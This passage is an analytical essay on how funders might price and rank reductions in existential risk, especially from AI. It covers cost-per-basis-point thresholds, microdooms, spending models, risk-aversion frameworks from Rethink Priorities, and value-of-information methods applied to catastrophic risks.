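Sempere drew both inputs from probability distributions and got a median of $4.2M and a mean of $5.4M per basis point of risk removed. He recommends the mean as the threshold. At that price, the funders' money would be just enough to remove all the risk. If they cannot remove all of it, they must be paying more than that per basis point on average, so any opportunity at or below the threshold is better than their typical grant.

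The threshold depends on how much money is available. Sempere based his estimate partly on Open Philanthropy having about $10B, some of which was for other causes. If the money available has doubled since then and the risk has not changed, the threshold should double too.

Sempere sets his ceiling by imagining the largest effort humanity could make. In this scenario, between 10 million and 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years, at annual wages of $20,000 to $200,000, and bring the risk down from 100% to zero. The middle values give about $32 trillion for 10,000 basis points, or $3.2 billion per basis point. Sempere would reject any intervention that costs more per basis point, because it would not solve the problem even if everyone contributed.

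He placed technical AI safety research between the two, as a benchmark for other projects to beat. He divided the AI safety community's total cost by the risk it had removed, assuming 300 to 10,000 people working for 3 to 7 years each at $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year. The result was $1.8M to $1.25B per basis point of risk removed. The range is wide mostly because he put the reduction in risk so far at anywhere from 0.01% to 2%.

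### What averting a catastrophe is worth and what to pay for it

These prices look low compared with the cost of a catastrophe. Sempere explains the difference with an example about headphones. A good pair is worth at least $6,000 to him in better concentration and mental health, and he would pay that if he had to. But excellent headphones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would be a mistake. Similarly, a funder should base what it pays to reduce existential risk on the cheapest reductions available, however much more they are worth.

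He thinks that mixing up the two questions has inflated the prices people quote. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%*, an online question, drew answers from about $100M to more than $70B. The table shows how much the prices differ depending on the question asked.

| Question | Calculation | Price of one basis point |
|---|---|---|
| What is it worth to Americans alive today? | 340 million people × $10M per life ÷ 10,000 | $340B |
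| What would match the cheapest ways to save lives? | 8 billion people × $5,000 per life ÷ 10,000 | $4B |
| At what price should funders be eager to buy? | Sempere's lowest threshold | $5.4M |

The second row is the right comparison for a donor deciding between malaria nets and AI safety. A related unit, the microdoom, is based on the same comparison. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so one basis point is 100 microdooms. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* equates a microdoom with 8,000 living people and prices it at $40M, or $5,000 per person.

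The same post gives three estimates of what one career in AI safety achieves. If growing the field from 350 to 10,000 people would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, and each new person contributes equally, each averts 10 microdooms. A model with diminishing returns gives 49. The third estimate assumes that the existing 350 people have already cut the risk by 10 points and divides the credit among them unequally, for an average of 286 and a median of about 31. That average doesn't show how much the next person would add, which is what a donor or job seeker needs to know.

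A price per basis point can rule out entire causes. The 2021 question cites an estimate of about one in a million for the risk from asteroids this century, which is a hundredth of a basis point. Removing all of that risk would be worth $30M at Sempere's ceiling and $54,000 at his lowest threshold. The United States spent close to $2 billion on planetary defence between 2015 and 2024, according to rough calculations in *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025). Some of that spending makes sense because asteroids can also destroy a city, and a measure of existential risk doesn't count that harm.

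A commenter on the microdoom post pointed out that the unit refers to total risk, so its size also depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose an initiative removes a 20% risk of catastrophe in the coming decade. If later decades are safe, it averts 200,000 microdooms. If each of the following nine decades carries the same 20% risk, it raises humanity's chance of surviving the century from 10.7% to 13.4%, and averts only about 27,000.

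### How large should the budget be?

Sempere takes the funders' money as given. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how much a whole society should set aside. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction that arrives after T years. If they spend x, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

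where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α shows how effective the money is. They choose x to maximise u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where y is income, u is the utility of consumption, V is the value of their future lives and β discounts the future.

Jones's baseline has a 1% risk after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. He values a life at $10M, the usual figure in American regulation, and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

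The baseline result fails a simple check, however. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP and removes 33 basis points of risk. Jones values the life remaining after ten years, with discounting, at about 120 times a year's consumption, and consumption equals GDP in his model. Removing 33 basis points is therefore worth 0.0033 × 120, or about 0.4 years' GDP, a quarter of the cost. The equations appear to count the benefits of ten years' spending but the cost of only one year's.

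With all ten years' costs included, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety at the baseline values, so the best amount to spend is zero. Large budgets are still justified if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. At 5%, the best amount in the corrected calculation is about 8% of GDP a year. At 1%, it is about 3% if society also counts one future generation the size of today's population, with each future life worth twice as much as a present one, as Jones assumes.

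His broader conclusion, that society spends far too little, has better support than his percentages do. In the baseline, the first reductions in risk cost about $1 trillion per basis point. Even the most expensive end of Sempere's range for technical research is hundreds of times cheaper, and a basis point is worth $340B to Americans alone. If that range is anywhere near right, the first extra billions are an excellent buy for a government. How much more to spend depends on how quickly the cheap opportunities run out, and neither model includes data on that. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* has the same problem, since its recommendations depend on how productive safety research is, "one number that nobody knows".

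Other economists reach similar conclusions using different methods. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a 1% risk. This figure assumes the risk can be eliminated completely, which may not be possible. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They add that democratic governments could not act on an argument that counts all future lives, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

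Chevalier agrees that society should invest significantly but doubts that governments will spend anything like Jones's amounts. She calculates that American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $0.75M per life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model. One explanation is that a country that reduces a global risk pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else. Another is that people may not regard extinction as equal to the sum of individual deaths.

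Such disagreements often come down to which lives and years a measure includes.

| Measure | Lives | Years |
|---|---|---|
| QARYs | None directly | Research over 60 years, with a 20% annual discount |
| Sempere's thresholds | Everyone who would live if humanity survives, without putting a number on them | Risk over roughly the next century |
| Microdooms | The same, or 8,000 living people each | Total risk, however long it lasts |
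| Jones's baseline | People alive today, at the American value of a life | A single risk after ten years, then remaining lifetimes with a 1% annual discount |

A much larger budget would also change what a ranking is for. In January 2026 Jones told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP on AI safety, or more than $310 billion a year. That is about 300 times what Coefficient Giving expected to grant for AI from its main donor in 2026. With that much money, nearly every useful project could get funding, so the question for most projects would be whether they do any good at all.

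### Ranking with ranges this wide

The order still matters at present budgets. The top of Sempere's range for technical research is about 700 times the bottom, and the choice of a single number to summarise it can change the decision. The table shows three summaries of his results. The last column converts the average number of basis points per $1M back to a price.

| Threshold | Median price | Mean price | Price implied by mean risk removed per dollar |
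|---|---|---|---|
| Funders should be eager | $4.2M | $5.4M | $3.5M |
| Technical safety research | $26.7M | $93.8B | $7.4M |
| Ceiling | $3.2B | $6.6B | $1.5B |

The mean price of technical research is far above the ceiling, which implies that a funder should reject it, but its price in the last column is close to the level at which funders should be eager. The mean is so high because the research removes almost no risk in some simulations, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a huge price. A funder with a fixed budget who wants to maximise expected benefit should use the last column, because expected benefit depends on how much risk each dollar removes on average.

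The choice also affects comparisons between projects. Suppose a rival project would certainly reduce risk by one basis point for $20M. It beats technical research on the median but loses on the last column, because a small chance that technical research reduces risk very cheaply raises its average.

With errors this large, small differences in estimated price mean little. Suppose two projects each have a 90% range as wide as the one for technical research, and their errors are independent. If one project's estimated cost is half the other's, the chance that it really is cheaper is about 60%. If its estimated cost is a tenth of the other's, the chance is 79%.

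Uncertainty that two projects share cancels out when they are compared, as it did for the grant maker choosing between two interpretability projects. If the uncertainty specific to each project spans only a tenfold range, the chance that the cheaper-looking project is actually cheaper rises to 76% when the estimated prices differ twofold and 99% when they differ tenfold. A price per basis point is therefore most dependable for ranking similar projects, although the main reason for a common unit was to compare very different ones.

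The highest estimates in a ranking also need to be reduced, because they tend to be overestimates. A commenter on the microdoom post cites an argument by Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, against taking expected-value estimates literally even when they are unbiased. The size of the correction depends on how much projects really differ. If the true values of 90% of projects fall within a 27-fold range, and the estimates have errors as large as Sempere's range, a project that looks 100 times as good as a typical one should count as only about 2.5 times as good.

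### When an initiative might do harm

All three of Sempere's thresholds assume that the work reduces risk. He is not sure that the AI safety community as a whole does so. He notes that people from its social circles were involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warnings about powerful AI may attract people who want to build it. His estimate for technical research counts only the benefits, on the grounds that such research is relatively harmless.

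The effect of possible harm on an initiative's price depends heavily on how likely the harm is. Suppose an initiative has probability p of adding as much risk as it would otherwise remove. Its expected benefit is then multiplied by 1 − 2p. At p = 30%, the price per basis point rises by a factor of 2.5, which is small compared with a 700-fold range. At 45% it rises tenfold, and above 50% the initiative increases expected risk.

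Dollars per basis point is a poor unit for ranking projects that may increase risk. A $10M project that is expected to add a quarter of a basis point of risk has a price of −$40M per basis point removed, so a list sorted from cheapest to most expensive would put it first. Sorting by basis points removed per $1M correctly puts it at the bottom. Rethink Priorities' model for comparing causes allows for some chance of a negative outcome.

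Estimating p is difficult. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* presents a 2026 model of adding one early-career researcher. It values the work as equivalent to donating a few million dollars a year, but the results are very sensitive to unknown inputs. In the discussion of the model, one participant suggested also including the chance that safety work is harmful and the increase in risk each time the field doubles. Another replied that newcomers should first be able to explain why past safety work did harm and how they would avoid repeating it.

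Two technical projects with similar aims probably have a similar chance of causing harm, so that chance may not affect their ranking. But a project that publishes ways to make models more capable could cause harm in a way that a study of existing models would not. A funder can ask about such risks before estimating a price, and Sempere suggests restricting grants to work that seems robustly good, such as interpretability. He concedes that this would still risk drawing more attention to powerful AI, but suggests that so many people now know about it that a little more attention may no longer matter.

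## How attitudes to risk change the ranking

In a ranking by expected benefit, a chance of doing harm lowers a project's score, and a project with a large chance of achieving nothing can still rank highly if its potential benefit is big enough. Many donors weigh one or both of these risks differently. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, has calculated how such attitudes change a ranking of projects in existential risk, global health and animal welfare.

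### How the cross-cause model values a project

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a model that expresses every project's value in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Users enter a range for each input, and the software draws 150,000 sets of values at random. For a risk-reduction project, it then compares the years of human life lived with and without the project.

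In each run, the software also draws at random whether the project works. In most runs the project achieves nothing, because it fails, because no catastrophe was coming, or because the catastrophe happens anyway. In a few runs it prevents an extinction, and in a few others it causes one. Multiplying each result by the chance of success would give the same average, but it wouldn't show how often the money achieves nothing.

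The default inputs for a large project on AI misalignment, costing $8B to $20B, were roughly these:

- a 97.3% chance of no effect;
- if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good and a 30% chance that it is bad;
- a reduction in existential risk of 0.1 to 5 percentage points if the effect is good;
- an increase 30% as large if the effect is bad.

The project therefore has a 1.9% chance of helping and a 0.8% chance of doing harm. Its expected effect is 0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3), or about 1.6% of what a success would achieve. If a success removes one percentage point of risk, the expected reduction is 1.6 basis points. The possibility of harm lowers this figure by only 13%.

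In the online discussion of the model, one user estimated that the project would reduce existential risk over the next century by about 0.6%. The inputs above imply an expected reduction of only about 0.08 percentage points, even if every success removed the full 5 points. The model's default for a successful small AI project was a reduction of only 0.0001 to 0.0055 points.

Staff at Rethink Priorities told users to put "very little trust" in these defaults, because the staff had failed to agree on better ones. One user noticed that a project against natural disasters scored about as well as the AI projects, although natural disasters are very unlikely to cause extinction. Staff explained that much of the project's value came from preventing smaller disasters.

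### How long the future lasts

By default, the model covers 1,000 years and limits the population to what the Earth can support. Users can extend the period, in which case humanity spreads through space at a constant speed in every direction. The population at time t is then proportional to (vt)³, where v is the speed, and the total number of life-years up to extinction at time T is proportional to v³T⁴. Doubling the speed therefore multiplies the total by 8 and doubling the time to extinction multiplies it by 16, while doubling the value of each life only doubles it. This is why Rethink Priorities found that speed and survival time mattered more than anything else.

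With a long future, 150,000 samples are too few. Even at the top of its default range, a small AI project that succeeds prevents extinction in only about 8 of them. The estimated value swung between positive and negative from one run to the next and stabilized only after billions of samples.

A long future also depends on the risk of extinction falling. If the risk stays at 10% per century, surviving this century gains humanity about 10 more centuries on average. The "time of perils" hypothesis is that the risk will fall sharply after this period. If it fell to 0.01% per century after this one, survival would gain about 10,000 centuries, so preventing a catastrophe now would be worth a thousand times as much. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* argues that the hypothesis needs so many uncertain premises that relying on it to put existential risk first may amount to fanaticism, which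 means letting tiny chances of enormous value outweigh everything else.

Some people expect the future to hold far more value than the model's defaults allow. A commenter on the 2023 model valued surviving the dangerous period at 10⁷⁰ happy lives, and feared the model would undervalue long-term work by a factor of more than 10²⁰. Another replied that if the population stayed at today's level, a future that large would require a risk of about 10⁻⁶⁰ per century. The first commenter thought most of the value lies in futures with almost no risk, even if these are unlikely.

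They disagree about how fast probability falls as value rises. The second commenter spread probability evenly over every order of magnitude from 10²³ to 10⁵⁴ lives, which gives a mean of 1.4 × 10⁵² lives. Raising the upper limit by a factor of 10³⁰, as one scenario about computing in a colder universe would allow, raises the mean by nearly as much. The expected value therefore depends almost entirely on the upper limit the forecaster chooses, and there is hardly any evidence about what that limit should be.

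### Three kinds of risk aversion

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, written by Laura Duffy, separates three attitudes that people often lump together.

- Aversion to bad outcomes gives extra weight to the worst states the world could end up in. It usually favours insurance against catastrophe.
- Aversion to making no difference gives extra weight to the chance that the donor's own money achieves nothing or does harm. It favours proven projects.
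- Aversion to unknown probabilities, or ambiguity aversion, penalises projects whose chances of success are themselves largely guesswork.

For the first attitude, Duffy uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. List the possible outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of an outcome at least as good as xᵢ. Then

REU = x₁ + Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ r(pᵢ) × (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)

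The donor is sure of at least x₁, and each later term adds an improvement weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of getting it. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = pᵃ with a greater than 1, each improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability. Rethink Priorities mentions one weighting that squares the probabilities (a = 2).

Duffy and her colleague Hayley Clatterbuck adapted the formula to the second attitude. In their version, the outcomes are the differences the donor makes to the world rather than states of the world, and zero means no difference. Another version, weighted linear utility, penalises harms in proportion to their size.

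For the third attitude, the analyst computes the expected difference under many plausible sets of inputs, then gives the worst results more weight than the best.

### A long shot against a sure thing

Suppose one initiative has a one-in-a-million chance of producing 10 billion units of benefit and otherwise produces none, while another is certain to produce 5,000 units. The first has an expected value of 10,000 units, so it ranks higher.

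A donor averse to making no difference multiplies 10 billion by (0.000001)ᵃ instead. If a is 1.1, the long shot is worth about 2,500 units and the sure thing is still worth 5,000, so the sure thing now ranks first.

An aversion of 1.1 is modest. In a choice between saving 10 people for certain and taking a chance of saving 1,000, expected value favours the gamble if the chance is above 1%, and a donor with an aversion of 1.1 requires 1.5%. The first two columns of the table show other degrees of aversion on the same scale.

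| Exponent a | Chance of saving 1,000 that matches saving 10 for certain | Value of the long shot if averse to making no difference | Value of the long shot if averse to bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected value) | 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.1 | 1.5% | 2,500 | 10,900 |
| 1.313 | 3% | 130 | 12,700 |
| 1.537 | 5% | 6 | 14,500 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.01 | 18,000 |

The two initiatives tie when a is about 1.05, which corresponds to requiring a chance of 1.25%. Few people know their own preferences that precisely. Duffy chose 5% as a moderate level of aversion, based on her intuition and a Twitter poll in which about a third of the risk-averse respondents required more than that. At 5%, the sure thing is worth more than 800 times as much as the long shot.

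The last column applies the same exponents to the state of the world. It assumes that the 10 billion units are the value of humanity's future and that humanity already has a 90% chance of reaching that future. The long shot raises this chance to 90.0001%, while the sure thing adds 5,000 units whatever happens. Aversion to bad outcomes now makes the long shot look better, because the long shot slightly reduces the chance of the worst result. When a is 2, its value is multiplied by twice the chance of reaching that future, or 1.8. If that chance were below 50%, the same attitude would make the long shot look worse than its expected value.

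Ambiguity aversion can also reverse the order. Suppose the estimates of the change in the chance of success from four equally plausible models are +3, +2, 0 and −1 in a million, which average one in a million, as before. A donor who gives more weight to the more pessimistic models, using weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, gets 0.3 in a million. The long shot is then worth 3,000 units and ranks below the alternative.

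### Which projects come first

Duffy compared two types of existential risk projects. The risky type has a higher expected value, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. The conservative type is more likely to help but helps less. She valued each type twice, once assuming that its effects last 100 to 1,000 years and once assuming that they last 10,000 to 100,000 years.

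The table gives scores from Rethink Priorities in powers of ten per $1,000. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit, and −5 means a loss of more than 100,000. The units differ between columns, so scores are comparable only within a column. The table uses moderate levels of aversion to making no difference and to bad outcomes, and the higher of the two levels of aversion to unknown probabilities in Duffy's summary.

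| Project | Expected value | Averse to making no difference | Averse to unknown probabilities | Averse to bad outcomes | Averse to bad outcomes and unknown probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, 10,000–100,000 years | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative, 10,000–100,000 years | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky, 100–1,000 years | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Conservative, 100–1,000 years | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
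| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Reducing ammonia in shrimp farms (hypothetical) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the effects last for the longer period, the risky project ranks first on expected value and for a donor averse only to bad outcomes. The conservative project ranks first in both columns that include unknown probabilities, where the risky project is worse than doing nothing. For a donor averse to making no difference, the animal projects rank highest, and all four existential risk projects rank below doing nothing even though their expected values are positive. This holds for anyone who would need at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people to choose that over saving 10.

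The ranking depends less on the length of the future than on the attitude to risk. If the effects last a hundredth as long, the risky project's expected-value score falls from 5 to 3, the same as the two animal projects. A change in the attitude to risk moves the same project from best in the table to worst.

Aversion to bad outcomes favors existential risk work less than *Causes and uncertainty* suggests. With this aversion, the risky long-term project's lead over malaria nets shrinks from four points to three. The scores are rounded to whole powers of ten, so the true change may be small, but the table shows no sign that the lead grows.

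The conservative long-term project scores −3 in one column and 4 in the next largely because the columns use different definitions of making a difference. In the first, the donor makes a difference only if the project prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, while in the second, lowering the probability of a catastrophe is enough. A safety researcher who slightly reduces the risk of a disaster that was never going to occur has achieved nothing on the first definition and something valuable on the second, and no evidence could show which definition is right.

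A funder's attitude to risk also changes how projects rank within one cause. A campaign for road safety laws with about a 24% chance of success has roughly the same expected value as malaria nets. If the funder has a low to moderate aversion to making no difference, the campaign's cost-effectiveness relative to nets falls by at least half. A funder who supports only AI safety faces the same choice between risky and conservative projects.

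### The argument over plain expected value

People have good reason to be cautious with their own money, because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. *Donating to high risk high reward charities* argues that this reason doesn't apply to donations, because their main purpose is to help other people, and the thousandth person saved gains as much as the first.

Aversion to making no difference can also produce bad results when many donors share it. If a million donors each choose the sure thing over an independent long shot, they produce 5 billion units in total. If they all choose the long shot, the expected total is 10 billion, with a 63% chance of at least one success. That 63% depends on the long shots being independent. AI safety projects that all rely on the same mistaken theory would fail together, however many donors fund them.

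This attitude is hard to defend if the donor's aim is a better world rather than a good record. Suppose the world will be worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. Project A adds 1 in either case, leaving it worth 1 or 11. Project B adds 12 to the bad case and subtracts 8 from the good one, leaving it worth 12 or 2. B is better for the world, since an equal chance of 2 or 12 is better than an equal chance of 1 or 11. But a donor who squares the probabilities of making a difference values A at 1 and B at −8 + 0.25 × 20 = −3, and so prefers A.

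Such a donor may end up funding nothing. *Better difference-making views* points out that almost every intervention could backfire in some way, and that counting all these risks against an intervention tends to favour inaction.

The main objection to plain expected value is that a large enough reward can justify any sacrifice, however improbable the reward, as long as its probability isn't zero. Rethink Priorities illustrates this with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet today and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. In practice, nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-hundred-million chance by judgement, yet the difference would cut the expected value of the long shot in the earlier example from 10,000 units to 100.

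*How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that risk aversion can also justify dividing a budget. Suppose two charities each have an independent 50% chance of turning a full donation into 1 unit of benefit, or half a donation into 0.5. The expected value is 0.5 units whether or not the donor splits the money. If a risk-averse donor squares the probability of reaching each level of benefit, giving everything to one charity is worth 0.25 and splitting is worth about 0.31.

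The objections on both sides have some force, and Rethink Priorities' leaders decided not to rely on a single rule for their own decisions. They use both expected value and risk-averse methods, and look for options that do well under all of them. Cage-free campaigns mostly meet that test, and their result was negative only at the highest level of aversion to large harms that Duffy tried.

### Letting donors choose their own attitudes

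In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a newer model to divide donations among funds for AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk, global health and animal welfare. At launch, the model estimated each fund's effects over six periods, from the first five years to beyond 500 years, under eight risk profiles. It combined these estimates using 14 worldviews, each a set of moral and factual assumptions with a probability attached. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first distribution was more than $700,000.

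Donors can make most of these judgements themselves with Donor Compass, a free online tool that recommends how to split their donations based on their answers to four questions. Its advanced mode lets them adjust every input, including their attitude to risk, the weight they give to each period and how the model combines conflicting worldviews. The fund's default inputs are public. Rethink Priorities recommends AI and nuclear funds run by Longview Philanthropy, and discloses that it has received grants from Longview.

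Attitudes to risk strongly influence the results. Animal welfare received about 46% of the allocation at launch. The model cuts the cost-effectiveness of funds outside AI safety by 40%, in case AI makes their work pointless. Staff chose that figure after informally asking several people. Raising the cut to 90% makes AI safety look six times better relative to everything else, but staff reported that it moved little extra money to AI, partly because a donor needs a certain attitude to risk to back long shots at all.

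The weight given to the distant future can matter just as much. Staff confirmed that allocations can be sensitive to whether a worldview gives a small weight or none to the period beyond 500 years. At launch, five of the 14 worldviews, with a combined probability of 30%, gave no weight to anything after 100 years.

Some settings remain arbitrary. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a profile that discounts the best 2.5% of outcomes and counts the rest in full, and calls the threshold a judgement call. This profile would discount the entire benefit of a one-in-a-million long shot, and also that of the large AI project in the 2023 model, which had a 1.9% chance of helping. With a threshold of 1%, nearly half of the AI project's chance of success would escape the discount. According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, a detailed analysis of how sensitive the recommendations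 are to such inputs was still in preparation.

### What an expected value leaves out

A ranking that lists the long shot at 10,000 units and the sure thing at 5,000 doesn't show that the long shot will almost certainly achieve nothing. It also omits the chance of harm and the share of the value that belongs to people who might live thousands of years from now.

An evaluator could add a few columns for each project: the chance that it helps, the chance that it does harm, the share of its value that arises after the first 100 years, and the degree of risk aversion at which it loses its place in the ranking. The last figure would be 1.05 for the long shot, so even a slightly risk-averse donor could see that the ranking may not apply to them.

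## A full analysis that includes the option to learn first

The previous sections ranked projects for funding using current estimates of each project's chances. A funder can often learn more before choosing, such as by running a pilot or commissioning a study. In the 1960s, Raiffa and Howard proposed a way to calculate the value of this option, according to *The value of hedging against energy storage uncertainties when designing energy parks* (2025).

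### What finding out is worth

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two options. X will certainly remove 5 units of risk. Y is equally likely to remove 12 units or none, so it removes 6 on average. Y therefore ranks first by expected benefit.

Now suppose a study would show beforehand whether Y works. If it does, the funder pays for Y and removes 12 units. If it doesn't, the funder pays for X and removes 5. The average is 8.5 units, so the study is worth up to 2.5 units. The general formula for the expected value of perfect information is

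EVPI = E[maxₐ v(a, s)] − maxₐ E[v(a, s)]

where v(a, s) is the value of option a if s is the true state of the world. The first term is the average result of learning s and then choosing, and the second is the best average available without learning it. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) describes the difference as the price a decision maker should be willing to pay for the information. It is never negative, as *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) sets out, because the funder can always ignore what the study finds.

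Separate scores for X and Y are not enough to calculate this value, because it depends on how likely each combination of their results is. In every row of this table, X removes 5 units on average and Y removes 6.

| How X performs | X if Y removes 12 | X if Y removes 0 | Average after learning | Value of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same either way | 5 | 5 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Works when Y works | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
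| Works when Y fails | 0 | 10 | 11 | 5 |

In the middle row, the funder would have no reason to switch from Y, whatever the study found. The funder gets Y's average of 6 with or without the study, so the study is worth nothing. Two projects built on the same theory of how AI systems go wrong might resemble this row. Projects built on rival theories would be closer to the last row, where the study is worth the most.

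As with triage, information is worth more when the choice is close. If X is certain to remove 5 units, the study is worth only 0.5 units when Y has a 90% chance of working, but 2.9 units when Y has a 42% chance, which makes the two options about equal.

Real studies are sometimes wrong. With even odds on Y, a pilot that gives the right answer 80% of the time is worth 1.3 units. An adviser who is right 62% of the time, the rate estimated earlier for safety researchers comparing two proposals, is worth 0.2 units. Advice that is right less than 58% of the time is worth nothing, because Y would still be the better choice even if the advice were against it.

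If waiting reduces the benefits by 20% each year, as the Center for AI Safety assumed for research, a one-year study leaves the funder with 6.8 units on average, still more than the 6 from choosing Y now. A two-year study leaves 5.4, so the funder should not wait for it.

The analysis so far assumes that the funder knows what it values. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the theory to people who are unsure, and proves that under broad conditions pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility. If Y is worth 12 on one view of which harms count and nothing on another, and the funder might settle on either, thinking it through is worth 2.5 units, the same as the study.

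### Barrett's method for catastrophic risks

In *Value of GCR Information*, Barrett (2017) applies this reasoning to global catastrophic risks (GCRs), events that could severely damage or destroy civilisation. Published estimates of the value of preventing such a catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity, so he measures only how much each dollar lowers its probability. The steps are as follows.

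1. The funder decides whether to pay for research before choosing a measure to reduce risk.
2. The analyst gives a range for the annual probability of each type of catastrophe. When these probabilities are small, their sum is close to the total risk.
3. The analyst gives ranges for the cost of each measure and for how much it reduces each risk. Doing nothing is also an option and costs nothing.
4. Software draws values from all the ranges thousands of times and finds the measure that removes the most risk per dollar each time.
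5. The analyst calculates the most the funder should pay for research. At that price, the best measure after research, with the research bill added to its cost, is exactly as cost-effective as the best measure before research.

This break-even rule takes the place of a fixed price per unit of risk, such as Sempere's thresholds. If c is a measure's cost and Δ is the risk it removes, the most the research is worth is

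w = c(before) × Δ(after) ÷ Δ(before) − c(after)

For example, a funder is about to spend $10M on a measure that removes 2 units of risk. Research then identifies another $10M measure that removes 3. At the first measure's rate of $5M per unit, removing 3 units would cost $15M, so the research was worth up to $5M.

On the standard rule, research that leaves the choice of measure unchanged has value only if it improves something else, such as the size or design of the programme. The estimate made before the research already averages over everything the research might find, so good and bad news about the measure cancel out. Barrett's suggestion that research can be worth paying for even if the best measure stays the same conflicts with this rule.

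### Asteroids, dark comets and a food stockpile

Barrett's illustration has two measures and three risks: visible asteroids and comets, dark comets called Damocloids, and nuclear war. Telescopes can find most large asteroids and comets years before an impact, but Damocloids reflect so little light that astronomers may miss them until they are close. A programme to track and redirect objects would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years and would deal only with the visible ones. A year's food for 7 billion people, at $0.70 a day each, would cost about $1,800 billion and would help people survive any of the three. The averages in the first row follow from Barrett's ranges.

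| | Visible objects | Dark comets | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual probability of catastrophe, per million | 0.6 | 7.8 | 367 |
| Reduction from tracking and redirection | 10–90% | none | none |
| Reduction from the food stockpile | 10–90% | 10–90% | 10–90% |

If the analysis covers only impacts, tracking lowers the annual probability by about 40 in a million per $1 trillion and food lowers it by about 2 in a million, and tracking is the better buy in 99.9% of the simulations. If the analysis also includes nuclear war, the reduction from food rises to about 100 in a million per $1 trillion, and food is the better buy in 80% of the simulations. Barrett estimates the value of perfect information at $400 million without nuclear war and $2 billion with it.

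The top-ranked measure in the wider analysis depends on the shape of the range for the annual probability of nuclear war. Barrett's most likely figure is 1 in 10,000, but his range extends to 1 in 1,000, which raises the average to 3.7 in 10,000. Food ranks above tracking only if the average is above about 1.3 in 10,000, so an analyst who entered only the most likely figure would have recommended tracking.

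The dollar values are even less reliable. The $400 million figure depends on about ten of Barrett's 10,000 simulations, the 0.1% in which food beats tracking. His derivation also treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages, which is generally wrong. The $2 billion figure is consistent with averaging the results of individual simulations, but averaging the costs and risk reductions first, as an intermediate step in the derivation does, gives roughly $300 billion.

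The two figures differ because in about a fifth of the simulations, research saves the funder from spending nearly $1.8 trillion on food. The lower figure excludes that saving, while the higher one treats it as money that could buy more risk reduction at the original price. Someone still has to decide what the saved money is worth, so the analysis needs a price for risk reduction even though it leaves out the value of a life.

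For harder risks, Barrett proposes that analysts first set rough upper and lower limits for every major risk and measure, then use the value of information to decide where to add detail. He doubts that a single damage threshold suits a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, and suggests estimating the probabilities of different possibilities instead. Fault trees might help, because they break an outcome down into the combinations of events that could produce it, which lets analysts estimate each event separately. The 2017 illustration contains no figures for AI.

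### Preparing for AI that comes soon or later

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, led a project to find out which uncertainties matter for choosing among AI safety projects. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, the grant was $119,670, and the plan was to model the marginal value of work aimed at different dates and kinds of AI, estimate the model's inputs, and make recommendations to funders and policymakers.

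Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares work on scenarios where human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work on scenarios where it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He argues that the early scenario, though less likely, may deserve more money than it gets. His reasons are that people can see more clearly what would help soon, and that only those working now can prepare for early AI, while many others will have time to work on the later problem.

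Nobody knows how hard either problem is, so he assumes that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. The next unit of work is then worth less in proportion to how much work the problem will receive altogether:

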